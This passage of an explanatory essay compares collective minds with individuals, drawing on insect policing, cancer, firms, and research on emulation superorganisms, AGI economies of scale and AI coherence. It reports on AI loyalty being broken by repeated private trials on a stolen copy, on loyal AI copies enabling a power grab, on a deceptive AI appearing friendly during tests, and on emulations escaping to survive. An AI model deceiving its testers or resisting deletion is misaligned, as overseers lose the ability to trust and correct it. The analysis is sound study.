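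Sandberg doubts that a borganism could ever get rid of all its mental parasites, since parasites seem to evolve in every lifelike system. He suggests it might do better to adopt harmless self-spreading ideas as a kind of immune system against harmful ones. He doesn't explain how the harmless ideas would work, but one might be the advice "Before you repeat a claim, check where it came from, and tell others to do the same."

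Such advice wouldn't have to reach every unit. If each carrier of a harmful idea would otherwise produce five more, making just over 80% of the units immune brings the average number of new carriers below one, and the idea dies out. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made AI agents almost completely immune, which suggests that such advice can work. But the researchers put the warning directly into the agents' instructions, so the agents didn't have to pass it on to each other. A warning that spread from unit to unit could change along the way, like any other idea. If "check where it came from" gradually turned into "distrust anything new", the units would start rejecting corrections as well.

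## Conflict between the units and the whole

A unit can also harm a collective without being mistaken about anything. Units that keep some autonomy may use it to benefit themselves while harming the rest, a problem Sandberg calls "the selfish Borg". People already tend to work less hard when many others share a task and nobody can trace the results back to them. In a borganism, one unit's successful way of cheating could spread as quickly as any other idea, and if enough units copied it, the borganism would weaken or fall apart.

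### When it pays to contribute

In Sotala and Valpola's summary, the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that group members who also have goals of their own have a reason to do less than they could and hope that the others will do the work. The problem is worst in large groups, where one person's effort makes almost no difference.

Suppose a contribution costs a member 1 and produces 10, which the group shares equally. In a group of *n*, the contributor gets back 10/*n*, so the contributor's own gain is

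10/*n* − 1,

which is positive only if the group has fewer than 10 members.

| Group size | Contributor's share | Contributor's gain | Each member's gain if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | +1 | +9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | +9 |
| 50 | 0.2 | −0.8 | +9 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | −0.99 | +9 |

In the group of 50, everyone would be much better off if all contributed, but each member does better by not contributing, whatever the others do.

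The group could fine members who don't contribute. If the group catches all of them, a fine of more than 0.8 is enough, but if it catches only one in ten, the fine has to be more than 8. Sandberg thinks this kind of accountability may be a simple remedy in a borganism, since its network is well suited to tracking what every unit does. He still expects some selfish strategies to be hard to detect.

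Members may also contribute because they care about one another, even if only a little. If each member of the group of 50 values other people's gains a tenth as much as their own, a contribution is worth 0.2 + 0.1 × 9.8 = 1.18 to the contributor, which is more than it costs. A tenth is enough in a group of any size.

### Bees that eat each other's eggs

In living collectives, kinship can lead members to help each other even if they don't care about each other. Natural selection can favour animals that help relatives, even when helping reduces their own reproduction, because relatives carry many of the same genes. But most relatives share only some of their genes, so their interests can still conflict.

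Worker honeybees can't mate, but they have ovaries and can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker's relatedness to a male is the share of her genes that she can expect him to carry. It is 1/2 for her own sons and 1/4 for the queen's sons, who are her brothers. For the sons of other workers, it averages

1/8 + 1/(4*n*),

where *n* is the number of males the queen has mated with, if each fathers an equal share of the workers. The 1/8 comes from genes that workers share through their mother. The other term comes from genes they share through a father, and it shrinks as *n* grows because fewer workers have the same father.

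| Queen's mates | Own sons | Queen's sons | Other workers' sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the queen has had more than two mates, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. The worker's genes then spread better if she destroys other workers' eggs and spares the queen's. But a worker is always most closely related to her own sons, so selection can favour workers that lay eggs and also stop other workers from doing so.

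Honeybee workers remove eggs laid by other workers, which biologists call worker policing. In *Male Production*, Ratnieks describes how he and Kirk Visscher tested this by putting eggs from queens and from workers side by side in the combs of 15 colonies. Within an hour, many of the workers' eggs were gone, while the queens' eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated against workers' eggs. A queen can police a small nest herself, but not a colony of up to 50,000 workers. Workers can police a colony of any size, because each additional worker can also police.

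Only about one male honeybee in a thousand is a worker's son. Policing seems to deter workers from laying eggs, as well as destroying the eggs they do lay. In a comparison of ten species, fewer workers tried to reproduce where policing caught more of their eggs. As in the example of the fine, cheating becomes less attractive as detection improves.

Relatedness may not be the main reason for policing, though. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that workers produced. In 30 of the 43 species in which workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, workers still produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller think the harm to the colony matters more, because workers that are laying eggs or fighting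 over who lays them aren't gathering food or feeding the young.

A later comparison of 109 species by Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks did find the link. Workers policed each other in all 7 species with suitable data where relatedness favoured it, but in only 7 of the 34 where it didn't. Even so, in species where relatedness favoured workers' sons, workers produced only about 14% of males on average. Both explanations are probably partly right, and Hammond and Keller themselves say kinship and costs may work together.

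Policing also depends on seeing what others do. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* reports on a colony whose queen had the equivalent of about 3.5 mates, so relatedness favoured policing. Yet workers were the mothers of 12 of the 18 males, possibly because their nests have many chambers, each holding only a few workers, so an ant can lay eggs where few others will find them.

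### Cancer

An animal's body avoids most of this conflict by starting from a single cell. Its cells are clones with a relatedness of 1, so a skin cell that dies without descendants loses nothing in evolutionary terms if its death helps the body reproduce. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts that cells had no conflict to resolve when the first small, many-celled bodies evolved. But as larger bodies evolved, mutations that could cause cancer brought conflict back.

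If a mutation that made a cell ignore the body's limits on growth occurred once in every billion cell divisions, a body of a thousand cells would almost never have one, while a body of a trillion cells would have acquired about a thousand by the time it was fully grown. Such mutant cells leave more descendants than their neighbours, so they spread within the body, even though this may kill the body and the cancer with it. The facial cancer of Tasmanian devils can outlive its host because it is contagious.

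The biologist Jacobus Boomsma argues that conflict had very little to do with the origin of either bodies or insect colonies. Bourke agrees about bodies but not about colonies, because colonies began as families rather than clones. A daughter could gain by replacing the queen, for example.

The biologist Michael Levin proposes a more ambitious theory of cancer in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019). He argues that electrical and chemical signals normally bind cells into a larger self, which has goals such as building and maintaining an organ. On this theory, a cell that loses contact with these signals becomes no more selfish than a normal cell, but its self shrinks to the size of one cell. It goes back to behaving like its single-celled ancestors, multiplying and moving to wherever conditions are best.

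The theory predicts that disrupting communication between cells could cause cancer in cells with normal genes, and that restoring it could control cancer in cells with damaged genes. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* cites experiments that support both predictions. In some, temporarily disturbing the signals between cells produced something resembling melanoma, without any damage to DNA. In others, researchers prevented or reversed tumours caused by human cancer genes by controlling the cells' electrical state.

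These results suggest that communication helps keep cells under control, but cells don't need selves for that. A doctor could accept every experimental result and still say that certain signals control when cells stop dividing, much as Ludwig explains a termite colony without attributing a goal to it. *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* (2026) also treats cancer as an electrical disorder, but presents this as an addition to existing explanations.

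Policing is the natural remedy if units defect because their interests have changed. If they defect because they have lost contact with the rest, reconnecting them might be enough. But reconnecting a unit that really has different goals would give it more opportunity to do harm.

### Colonies, bodies and firms on two scales

In *What is an organism?*, Queller and Strassmann rate groups separately on how much their parts actually cooperate and how much they actually conflict. They call a group an organism if its parts cooperate a lot and conflict very little. The parts needn't touch or have the same genes.

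| | Little conflict | Much conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Much cooperation** | Organisms, such as a mouse or a honeybee colony | Societies, such as a human city |
| **Little cooperation** | Simple groups, such as a clone of aphids | Competitors, such as a lion and a gazelle |

A honeybee colony counts as an organism even though its workers have different interests, because policing keeps nearly all of the conflict from having any effect. Queller and Strassmann don't classify firms, but most would probably be societies, because employees cooperate closely but also compete for promotion, hide mistakes from their managers and leave for better offers. A liver cell that behaved in similar ways would endanger the body. A small family restaurant might be closer to an organism than a bank whose traders compete for bonuses.

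*Contextual organismality* objects that giving a group a single position on such a graph treats that position as fixed. A firm's position can change during a strike, when it has far more conflict and less cooperation than a month before, with the same people and machines.

The aphids are the most useful example for thinking about artificial minds because they show that removing conflict is not enough to make a group act as one. The members of a clone have the same genes and no conflict of interest, yet in most species they do little for one another. Some social aphids do cooperate, and Queller and Strassmann count their clones as organisms.

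### The case for collectives of copies

A collective mind made of software might avoid selfish units altogether if all its units were copies of one mind. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

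This readiness would be very valuable to an employer. A worker's productivity varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. The employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for every short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. The superorganism could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best student and delete the rest. Its members would consent to being deleted, whereas emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape.

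Shulman expects competition to spread this arrangement. If anyone can make more workers by copying them, wages could fall until they barely cover the cost of running an emulation. Even a modest productivity advantage would then let superorganisms outbid more self-concerned emulations for computers.

Wei Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would let companies grow much larger. Large companies have advantages, such as spreading their fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people grows faster than the number of people, partly because employees have different aims, so managers have to monitor them and work out whom to believe. This eventually stops companies from growing. If every worker were an AGI that wanted what the chief executive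 wanted, nearly all the costs due to differing values would disappear. Wei Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the entire economy.

### Do copies want the same thing?

Both arguments require copies that want the same outcome, and having the same character doesn't guarantee that. If a selfish Amy copies herself 49 times, each of the 50 Amys wants the best office for herself. They have the same values, but as in Olson's group of 50, each gains by leaving the work to the others. A reader's comment on *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson's reply to Shulman, argues that emulations that all believe the individual comes first won't form much of a superorganism.

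This is why Shulman builds willingness to die into his definition. He thinks suitable people already exist. Depending on their view of personal identity, some might consider being deleted and replaced by last night's copy no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and rebuilt elsewhere. But he points out that the question was about having a successor, not about being deleted while a sibling copy carries on. Others might die for a cause, as soldiers do, if they knew that copies would continue their work.

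He also gives a reason why even a fairly selfish person might create unselfish copies. If Amy cares equally about all her future copies, she would prefer them to care equally about each other, and could train them to do so. This works only if she acts before she is copied, because afterwards each copy may prefer that the others become unselfish first.

### Same values, different situations

Even copies that want the same thing can fail to coordinate. If two copies of an altruistic doctor work in different hospitals, each may ask for the last ventilator because she can see only her own patient. Unlike rival departments of a firm, the copies have no reason to lie to each other, but someone still has to compare the two cases, which takes time and bandwidth.

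People who share the same values can still get stuck in a bad outcome where nobody gains by changing course alone, although Wei Dai counts such outcomes among the problems that shared values would remove. The pianist and bassist who both play the safe ending want the same thing, but to do better, each needs confidence in what the other will do. Copies may find this easier because each can ask what she would do in the other's place, but this can mislead them if the other has seen something different.

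Hanson makes this objection more generally. He thinks shared values help people coordinate, but perhaps not by much, and that contracts, trade and property rights could provide most of Shulman's gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to the terms on which each copy would live and end. Hanson also observes that existing organisms and organisations share values much more within a brain or a team than across a species or a nation. He concludes that copying might make organisations somewhat larger, but that it gives no reason to expect one that covers the whole economy.

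AI copies might share what they learn as well as their values. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical firm in which millions of copies pass on everything they learn, so that the firm looks like one intelligence from outside. If this worked, the copies would soon have each other's information. But in a firm of a million copies, no copy can study everything the other 999,999 learned that day.

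### Keeping copies the same

Copies stop being identical as soon as they have different experiences. One that negotiates with suppliers all year may come to care about winning, while another that answers complaints may become sympathetic to customers. Shulman's solution is to delete each copy before its values can drift and replace it from the same saved state, much as skin cells die on a schedule and are replaced.

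Hanson replies that resetting the copies would also delete what they have learned. A worker that improves by 1% a day will be twice as productive after 70 days if it keeps its memories, but no better if it is reset every night. The organisation could save the improved worker as a new template, which Shulman allows, but the template would keep any change in values along with the new skills. Hanson doubts that a large mind stores its values in a separate file that an engineer could copy back.

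Different jobs make this worse. One mind may be unable to combine the skills of the negotiator and the complaints officer, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Some writers expect AI systems to avoid this problem. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* suggests that an AI that masters a field could give others the relevant weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A reader questions whether this would work once AI systems keep learning on the job, because copies that had each rewritten their weights for different work might no longer be compatible.

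Shulman's argument is therefore strongest for many short jobs of the same kind, where a worker loses little by forgetting. For long and varied work, an organisation of copies has to either choose between letting the copies learn and keeping them uniform, or spend effort testing their loyalties as they change.

### Infiltrators

Sotala and Valpola worry about minds that enemies build to join a group and damage it. Such a mind might have hidden goals, carry false information or have a fault that disrupts the group's thinking when it connects. It needn't be lying, since its makers could leave it unaware of the flaw. So before two minds merge, each has to believe that the other is both honest and right about itself.

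A group that accepts only exact copies of one saved mind can detect impostors by comparing each newcomer with the original. Once the group lets its copies learn, loyal ones no longer match the original either, so the group has to judge which changes are harmless.

Copies also have a weakness that a varied group lacks. An enemy who stole one could use Shulman's method for testing loyalty to find out how to break it, running the copy in private thousands of times and trying different lies and arguments until one worked. The same trick would probably work on every other copy.

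Shulman applies his idea to distrust between superorganisms. Two countries, each run by copies of a different mind, could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Each team would send only short, public messages, so that nobody could hide a code in them, and would return regularly to its saved state, so that it couldn't carry secrets home. The countries would still need this elaborate policing between them even if conflict had disappeared within each one.

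### Capture and sacrifice

A collective without selfish units may be more dangerous in the wrong hands. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai suggests that some countries may put all their productive resources under one AGI, which might obey a supreme leader or a small group, and that these countries could then outcompete those that refuse. In his example of a company staffed by AIs loyal to the chief executive, the conflict between the chief executive and the workers disappears, but the owners have no protection from the chief executive. If the staff were human, the owners might hear from an accountant who refused to falsify the books.

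Shulman describes an army, civil service and police force staffed by copies of one mind, perhaps with one copy to watch each of the other residents. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Each copy would regularly return to its original state, so neither the regime nor its opponents could count on officials gradually changing their minds.

Differences between units are a safeguard against a leader seizing power. If a leader needs the help of 100 commanders, and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the commanders are identical copies who receive the same order in the same circumstances, they all give the same answer, so the chance that all of them agree is 90%.

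The collective may also turn against its own units even if no outsider has captured it. Sandberg warns that a borganism's goals could eventually become incompatible with those of the units that formed it. He points out that bodies and insect colonies regularly sacrifice their parts. The whole loses little by sacrificing a unit when the units are nearly identical, and even less when it can restore them from backups.

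Shulman shows how this could affect war. In one example, a country can destroy its enemy with a first strike, but retaliation will kill 90% of its own population. To ordinary people, a 90% chance of death is a very good reason not to attack. A superorganism might see the losses as little different from its daily deletions. If its numbers doubled every three weeks, it would return to full size in about ten weeks. The threat of retaliation might therefore not deter it as it would a country of self-concerned people.

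The units' consent is only a partial answer. Builders who want disposable workers will select minds that agree to be disposable, so their agreement doesn't show that the arrangement is good for them. It also matters whether each unit has experiences of its own. A skin cell presumably can't care about what it loses, but an emulated person might.

Units would have more protection if they could disconnect at will, because the borganism would have to offer them something better than life outside it. But a unit could also take its share and leave before its turn to contribute, and Sandberg thinks frequent departures would disrupt the shared thinking that makes a borganism useful. In the most tightly linked borganisms, a unit might depend on the others for so much of its thinking that it couldn't leave. People considering such a link would have to settle the terms of leaving before they joined,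 while they could still refuse.

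## How the weaknesses of collectives and individuals compare

Anyone who joined a borganism would trade the weaknesses of a single mind for those of a collective. The table compares the two, with ordinary organisations in between. The last column is the least certain because its entries are extrapolated from insect colonies, computer networks and teams of AI agents to minds that nobody has built.

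| | Individual human mind | Human organisation | Closely linked collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Conscious reasoning goes one step at a time | Many people work at once, each at human speed | Fast if its units are fast, but distance adds delay |
| Attention | Usually one thing at a time | Each department attends to its own problems | One focus or several, depending on the links |
| Memory | Fades, and ends at death | Files last, but know-how leaves with the staff | Units can share memories and back them up |
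| Self-knowledge | People often misjudge their own motives | Bad news may not reach the top | Could track every unit, or be unaware that it has any |
| Openness to argument | A person can answer questions and think again | Depends on a few people at the top | Good reasons can spread quickly, but so can bad ones |
| Loss of a part | A small brain injury can destroy an ability | Can usually replace people who leave | Survives if other units can take over |
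| Internal conflict | Mixed wishes, but only one body | Departments pursue conflicting goals | Little if units share their aims, but selfish ones can cheat |
| Correlated error | Second thoughts often repeat the first mistake | Lower if people judge independently | High if units are alike or copy one another |

Most of the disagreement is about speed, openness to argument, internal conflict and correlated error.

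### Are corporations already superintelligent?

Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised Shulman's superorganisms, notes that people reason consciously in sequence, while large groups mostly reason in parallel. This makes it harder to find out what a group thinks at any one time.

It also lets groups do things that no individual could. Kuipers (2012) thinks that a robot takeover is very unlikely and that people overlook the artificial intelligent agents they already live with, which are corporations. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that a corporation's abilities depend on the task. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because they can work on different parts at once. A game of Go doesn't divide up like this. If Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have sent its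 best player, but the rest of its staff would have added little. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who voted on their moves over the internet.

A simple model shows the limit. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, and 40 of those days go on steps that each depend on the one before. If *n* people share the other work equally, the project takes

40 + 60/*n*

days. Ten people need 46 days and 60 people need 41, but no number of people can finish in 40.

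Yudkowsky thinks that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Companies usually choose worse strategies than their smartest employee would, and often seem to do worse than their chief executive would alone. This is an impression, and it is hard to check because few companies try their smartest employee's strategy. Prediction markets can pool forecasts, but nobody knows a comparable way to pool strategic skill.

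He argues that a superintelligent AI would escape most of these limits. It could think faster than people and put extra computing power into one big mind, whereas a company has to hire more people who communicate by talking. It could also rewrite its basic methods of thinking, which a company can't do to its executives' brains. He also expects it to make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. This last advantage is less certain, because even copies with the same values can get in each other's way when they have different information.

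Yudkowsky therefore rejects the argument that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than corporations. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* also accepts the comparison only in a limited sense. Among the philosopher Nick Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence, corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, but he reserves that term for systems much more powerful than existing human groups.

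So a corporation is slow mainly because its human members are slow and can exchange only limited information with each other. Faster units that could exchange more information would avoid much of this delay. The 40 days of steps that must be done in order would still limit how much extra units could help, but they would delay a single mind just as much.

### Arguing with a group

Hanson thinks it is especially hard to reason with what he calls a mob, a loose community held together by gossip and status, which can be as large as a worldwide elite. A person who learns that two of her opinions conflict can give one up, but a mob that contradicts itself, like the general public in Pettit's example, has nobody who can respond on its behalf.

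The members also have little reason to correct the mob's beliefs. One member's accuracy hardly affects what the mob does, while agreeing with the party line makes that member look loyal. So Hanson expects mobs to get stuck on popular beliefs. He thinks individuals are better at considering how they might be wrong.

Formal organisations are in between. They can hold discussions and respond to arguments, but mostly through the few people near the top. Subordinates may also flatter their managers or hide bad news from them.

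Hanson adds that formal organisations devote few resources to abstract thought, whereas a brain spreads its resources fairly evenly across levels of abstraction. In the hierarchy of 1,024 units from the section on communication, the top three levels contain only seven units, or 0.7% of the total. If only these seven consider the organisation's purpose, the organisation has very little capacity to rethink it. Counting only these units exaggerates the problem, though, because a firm can set up a research department or hire advisers to help its executives think.

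Hanson offers these as observations, without data. Individuals can also be very hard to persuade, particularly when their job or friendships depend on a belief, which gives them the same incentive as a member of a mob. So this weakness comes partly from what human members stand to gain and partly from the narrow route to the top. A borganism with wide links could put an objection to all its units at once, but it would still need a procedure for turning their reactions into an answer, which a single person usually doesn't need.

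### Conflicts that firms never settle

*Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (Little, 2019) argues that organisations are much less unified than people. When a government faces a foreign crisis, its picture of the situation combines reports from intelligence officers, soldiers and trade specialists, who use different methods and have different interests. Two of its agencies may also work against each other, whereas a person usually avoids doing one thing while knowing that it will undo another. An organisation's goals can change quickly as departments or outside interests gain and lose power. Even when its leaders agree on a plan, the people who carry it out may have other priorities.

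Little compares this with Arrow's theorem and suggests, by analogy rather than proof, that no design for a large organisation can guarantee consistency. His comparison between organisations and individuals also relies on a fairly flattering picture of individuals. He admits that people suffer from weak will and self-deception, but doesn't measure how often they undermine themselves compared with organisations.

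Richard Cyert and James March gave a more detailed account of how firms live with conflict in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. According to *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, they thought that firms never fully resolve the conflicts between their goals. Managers keep these conflicts under control in several ways:

- They deal with goals one after another instead of weighing them all together.
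- They give each department its own, narrower goal.
- They use spare money and staff to satisfy several demands at once.
- They form temporary alliances around particular decisions.

Suppose a firm wants to make a profit of at least £10 million and deliver orders within five days. Profit falls to £8 million, so the managers dismiss some drivers. Profit rises to £11 million, but deliveries now take eight days. With profit on target, the managers turn to deliveries and hire new drivers. Deliveries then take four days, but profit falls back to £8 million. Each decision makes sense on its own, yet the firm could keep paying to dismiss and replace drivers for years. If some number of drivers would meet both targets, the managers may find that number and stop.

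A firm can deal with its goals one at a time and still be coherent. Henrich Greve and other researchers found that firms reacted to poor results on a less important goal only when they were doing well on a more important one. A firm that always uses the same order of priority follows a stable rule, even if weighing the goals together might produce better decisions. But *Content and process* warns that this research assumes everyone accepts the order and it stays the same.

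Some firms don't follow such a simple order, in which an airline that is losing money would postpone spending on safety. Vibha Gaba and Greve found that low profits made airlines respond more strongly to safety problems when deciding which aircraft to keep. They suggest that managers in trouble focus on whatever threatens the firm's survival, and an accident could destroy an airline.

Yudkowsky points to another source of conflict: a company's decision-makers have lives of their own, so they won't do just anything for its sake. A company might benefit from having a rival's chief executive murdered, but the people who arranged the murder would risk prison, and in this case the internal conflict protects everyone else.

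### Does intelligence make a mind less coherent?

AI safety researchers often worry that a very intelligent AI would consistently pursue one wrong goal. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggests that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. He points out that people are probably the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly change their goals and sabotage themselves.

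To test this, he recruited 14 people with scientific backgrounds. Four listed AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both made a list and ranked it.) None of them knew the theory, and each saw the entries in a random order. Within every category, including organisations, the entries that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group.

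Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study and lists several reasons for caution. It collected the opinions of a few similar people who knew him. They mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of planning. For example, a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that puzzle us.

The survey doesn't clearly support the view that organisations are less coherent than people. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an organisation's rules might direct its members toward a more coherent goal than they could achieve separately, which is the opposite of what Little expects. But comparing organisations with people is risky. At least one person ranked every organisation above every human for intelligence because organisations are made of humans, and didn't know how else to compare them.

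The question about coherence also combined two different properties: whether something seems to pursue a single fixed goal, and whether it undermines itself. A charity that runs schools, clinics and farms may have many goals without undermining any of them. A commenter on the theory gives Google as an example of how an organization can become more capable but less coherent, since it was probably better coordinated when it had fewer than ten employees but can do far more now.

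An incoherent collective can still do harm. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently. If a person has a capability of 10 and uses 80% of it coherently, their effectiveness is 8, while a company that has a capability of 1,000 and uses only 30% of it coherently reaches 300. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, similarly argues that we should ask how much influence a system has on the world, whether or not it is coherent.

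### Measuring inconsistent mistakes

In a follow-up that includes Sohl-Dickstein, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements of AI models. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

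Suppose the right answer is 100. One model always outputs 110, while another outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model is right on average, so its error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were less consistent with each other, so the trend wasn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

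Size had a mixed effect on how consistent the errors were. In one family of models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were no more consistent and perhaps less so. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

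*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0, so it counts as perfectly coherent. A nearly perfect system scores close to 1 if its rare mistakes are random, even though it could still pursue a goal very effectively. A reply on the researchers' behalf accepts that the word "coherence" caused confusion and that they studied only whether a model's errors are consistent across attempts.

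Another commenter partly defends the study, arguing that a capable system with a fixed wrong goal should usually fail the same way each time, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against such a goal. The critic answers that a deceptive system could look inconsistent but friendly during testing. Given both points, the results are still weak evidence about AI systems much more capable than those in the study.

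They are even weaker evidence about collectives. The three judges in the contract case would return the same contradictory findings however often they voted, so their court would show no variance. A low score on this measure therefore doesn't show that a group's goals are consistent. Researchers could still use it to compare a team of AI agents with a single agent, since they can restart both and repeat the same task, which they can't do with a company.

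### If every mind is a collective

In the *Prologue* to his book *The Society of Mind*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky describes an individual mind as a society of many small processes, each mindless by itself. Comparing collectives with individuals assumes that they are different kinds of things, which Minsky denied.

*All intelligence is collective intelligence* (Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to all intelligent behaviour. Ant colonies, bodies, brains and cultures all consist of parts that interact and organise themselves in ways that help the whole. The line between one creature and many is also blurred. Slime moulds, for instance, live as single cells for part of their lives and then gather into something like one body. Falandays and colleagues ask what "individual intelligence" could still mean if every apparently individual intelligence works through interacting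 parts. They propose a scale that runs from loose groups to systems whose parts depend heavily on one another, such as human brains.

The argument makes a strict division between collectives and individuals hard to defend. But two systems with interacting parts can still fail in very different ways. Unlike neurons, employees can resign, work for a rival and survive for long on their own.

Another difference that remains despite the objection is how long a conflict can stay unsettled. *The Society of Mind*, a set of slides by Muco (2015), summarises Minsky's principle that the longer a conflict lasts among the processes under an agent's control, the weaker that agent becomes against its competitors, until others take over. Someone who can't decide whether to read or write may end up making lunch. In a firm, however, two departments can disagree for years while both keep their budgets.

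Collectives are more prone than individuals to act on conflicting goals at the same time, partly because a person has only one body. Someone who wants to go both left and right has to do one first, whereas a firm's parts can act separately, so it can open a branch in Leeds and close another there in the same week. Such clashes would be rarer if the parts could share more information, but they couldn't be prevented entirely if the parts were too far apart to consult one another in time.

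Other weaknesses depend less on having parts and more on what the parts are like:

| Weakness of organisations | Where it mainly comes from | Would a borganism have it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow thinking | Human speed and narrow links | Less, except over long distances |
| Scattered attention | Parts with separate tasks | Yes, if it has several centres of attention |
| Lost know-how | Human members who leave | Not if it backs up what its units know |
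| Poor self-knowledge | Narrow links, and people who hide bad news | Probably less |
| Resistance to argument | Rewards for loyalty, and few people near the top | Perhaps less, if it protects dissent |
| Failure when one part is lost | Too much reliance on that part | Yes, if it has a central unit |
| Conflicting goals | Parts with different aims or information | Less, if its units want the same outcome |
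| Shared mistakes | Parts that are alike or copy one another | Yes, and probably more |

Correlated error differs from the other weaknesses because a single mind has it in an extreme form. A person who checks their own sum may repeat the mistake. A group of identical units is therefore no worse than an individual in this respect, but it loses much of the advantage a varied group could have.

### Similar units or varied ones

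A collective that wants to reduce conflict has a reason to use similar units. *Content and process* notes that managers cooperate more easily when they see the firm and its surroundings in the same way. But similar units also tend to make the same mistakes, while varied units are more prone to conflict.

Suppose a collective has to estimate the cost of a factory that will really cost £100 million. Its units are copies of one mind that tends to guess £110 million, with a typical scatter of £10 million around that figure. The typical error of an average of *n* independent guesses, in millions of pounds, is

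√(10² + 10²/*n*).

The first term is the bias that every copy shares, and the second is the scatter. One copy is typically wrong by about £14 million, and 100 copies together by about £10 million. Adding more copies beyond that hardly helps. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged several answers from one AI model. The variance shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, while the bias remained.

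Now suppose that half of the 100 units tend to guess £110 million and the other half £90 million, with the same scatter. Their biases cancel, and the average is typically wrong by only £1 million. But the two halves disagree by about £20 million, so they may argue about whether to build the factory. They benefit from their differences only if they agree to average their guesses or have some other way to settle the disagreement. Real biases also rarely cancel so completely. If the second half tended to guess £104 million, the average would still be about £7 million too high.

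Ideally, a collective's units might want the same outcome but think in different ways. This would remove one cause of conflict without making all the units repeat the same mistakes. It is hard to arrange, because the experiences that give people different ways of thinking also tend to give them different interests. Even AI models from different developers can make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel showed.

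*Content and process* describes a study of the electronics company Motorola that shows how differences in outlook can turn into a fight over resources. Head office and the division developing a new technology saw it as an opportunity, while an established division saw it as a threat. The divisions competed for money and customers, and eventually the company separated them. This let each division concentrate on its own technology and turned a destructive conflict into useful competition. But separation only works when the parts can do without each other. If two engineers each know half of what is wrong with a machine, separating them would stop their arguments but make them less likely to find the fault.
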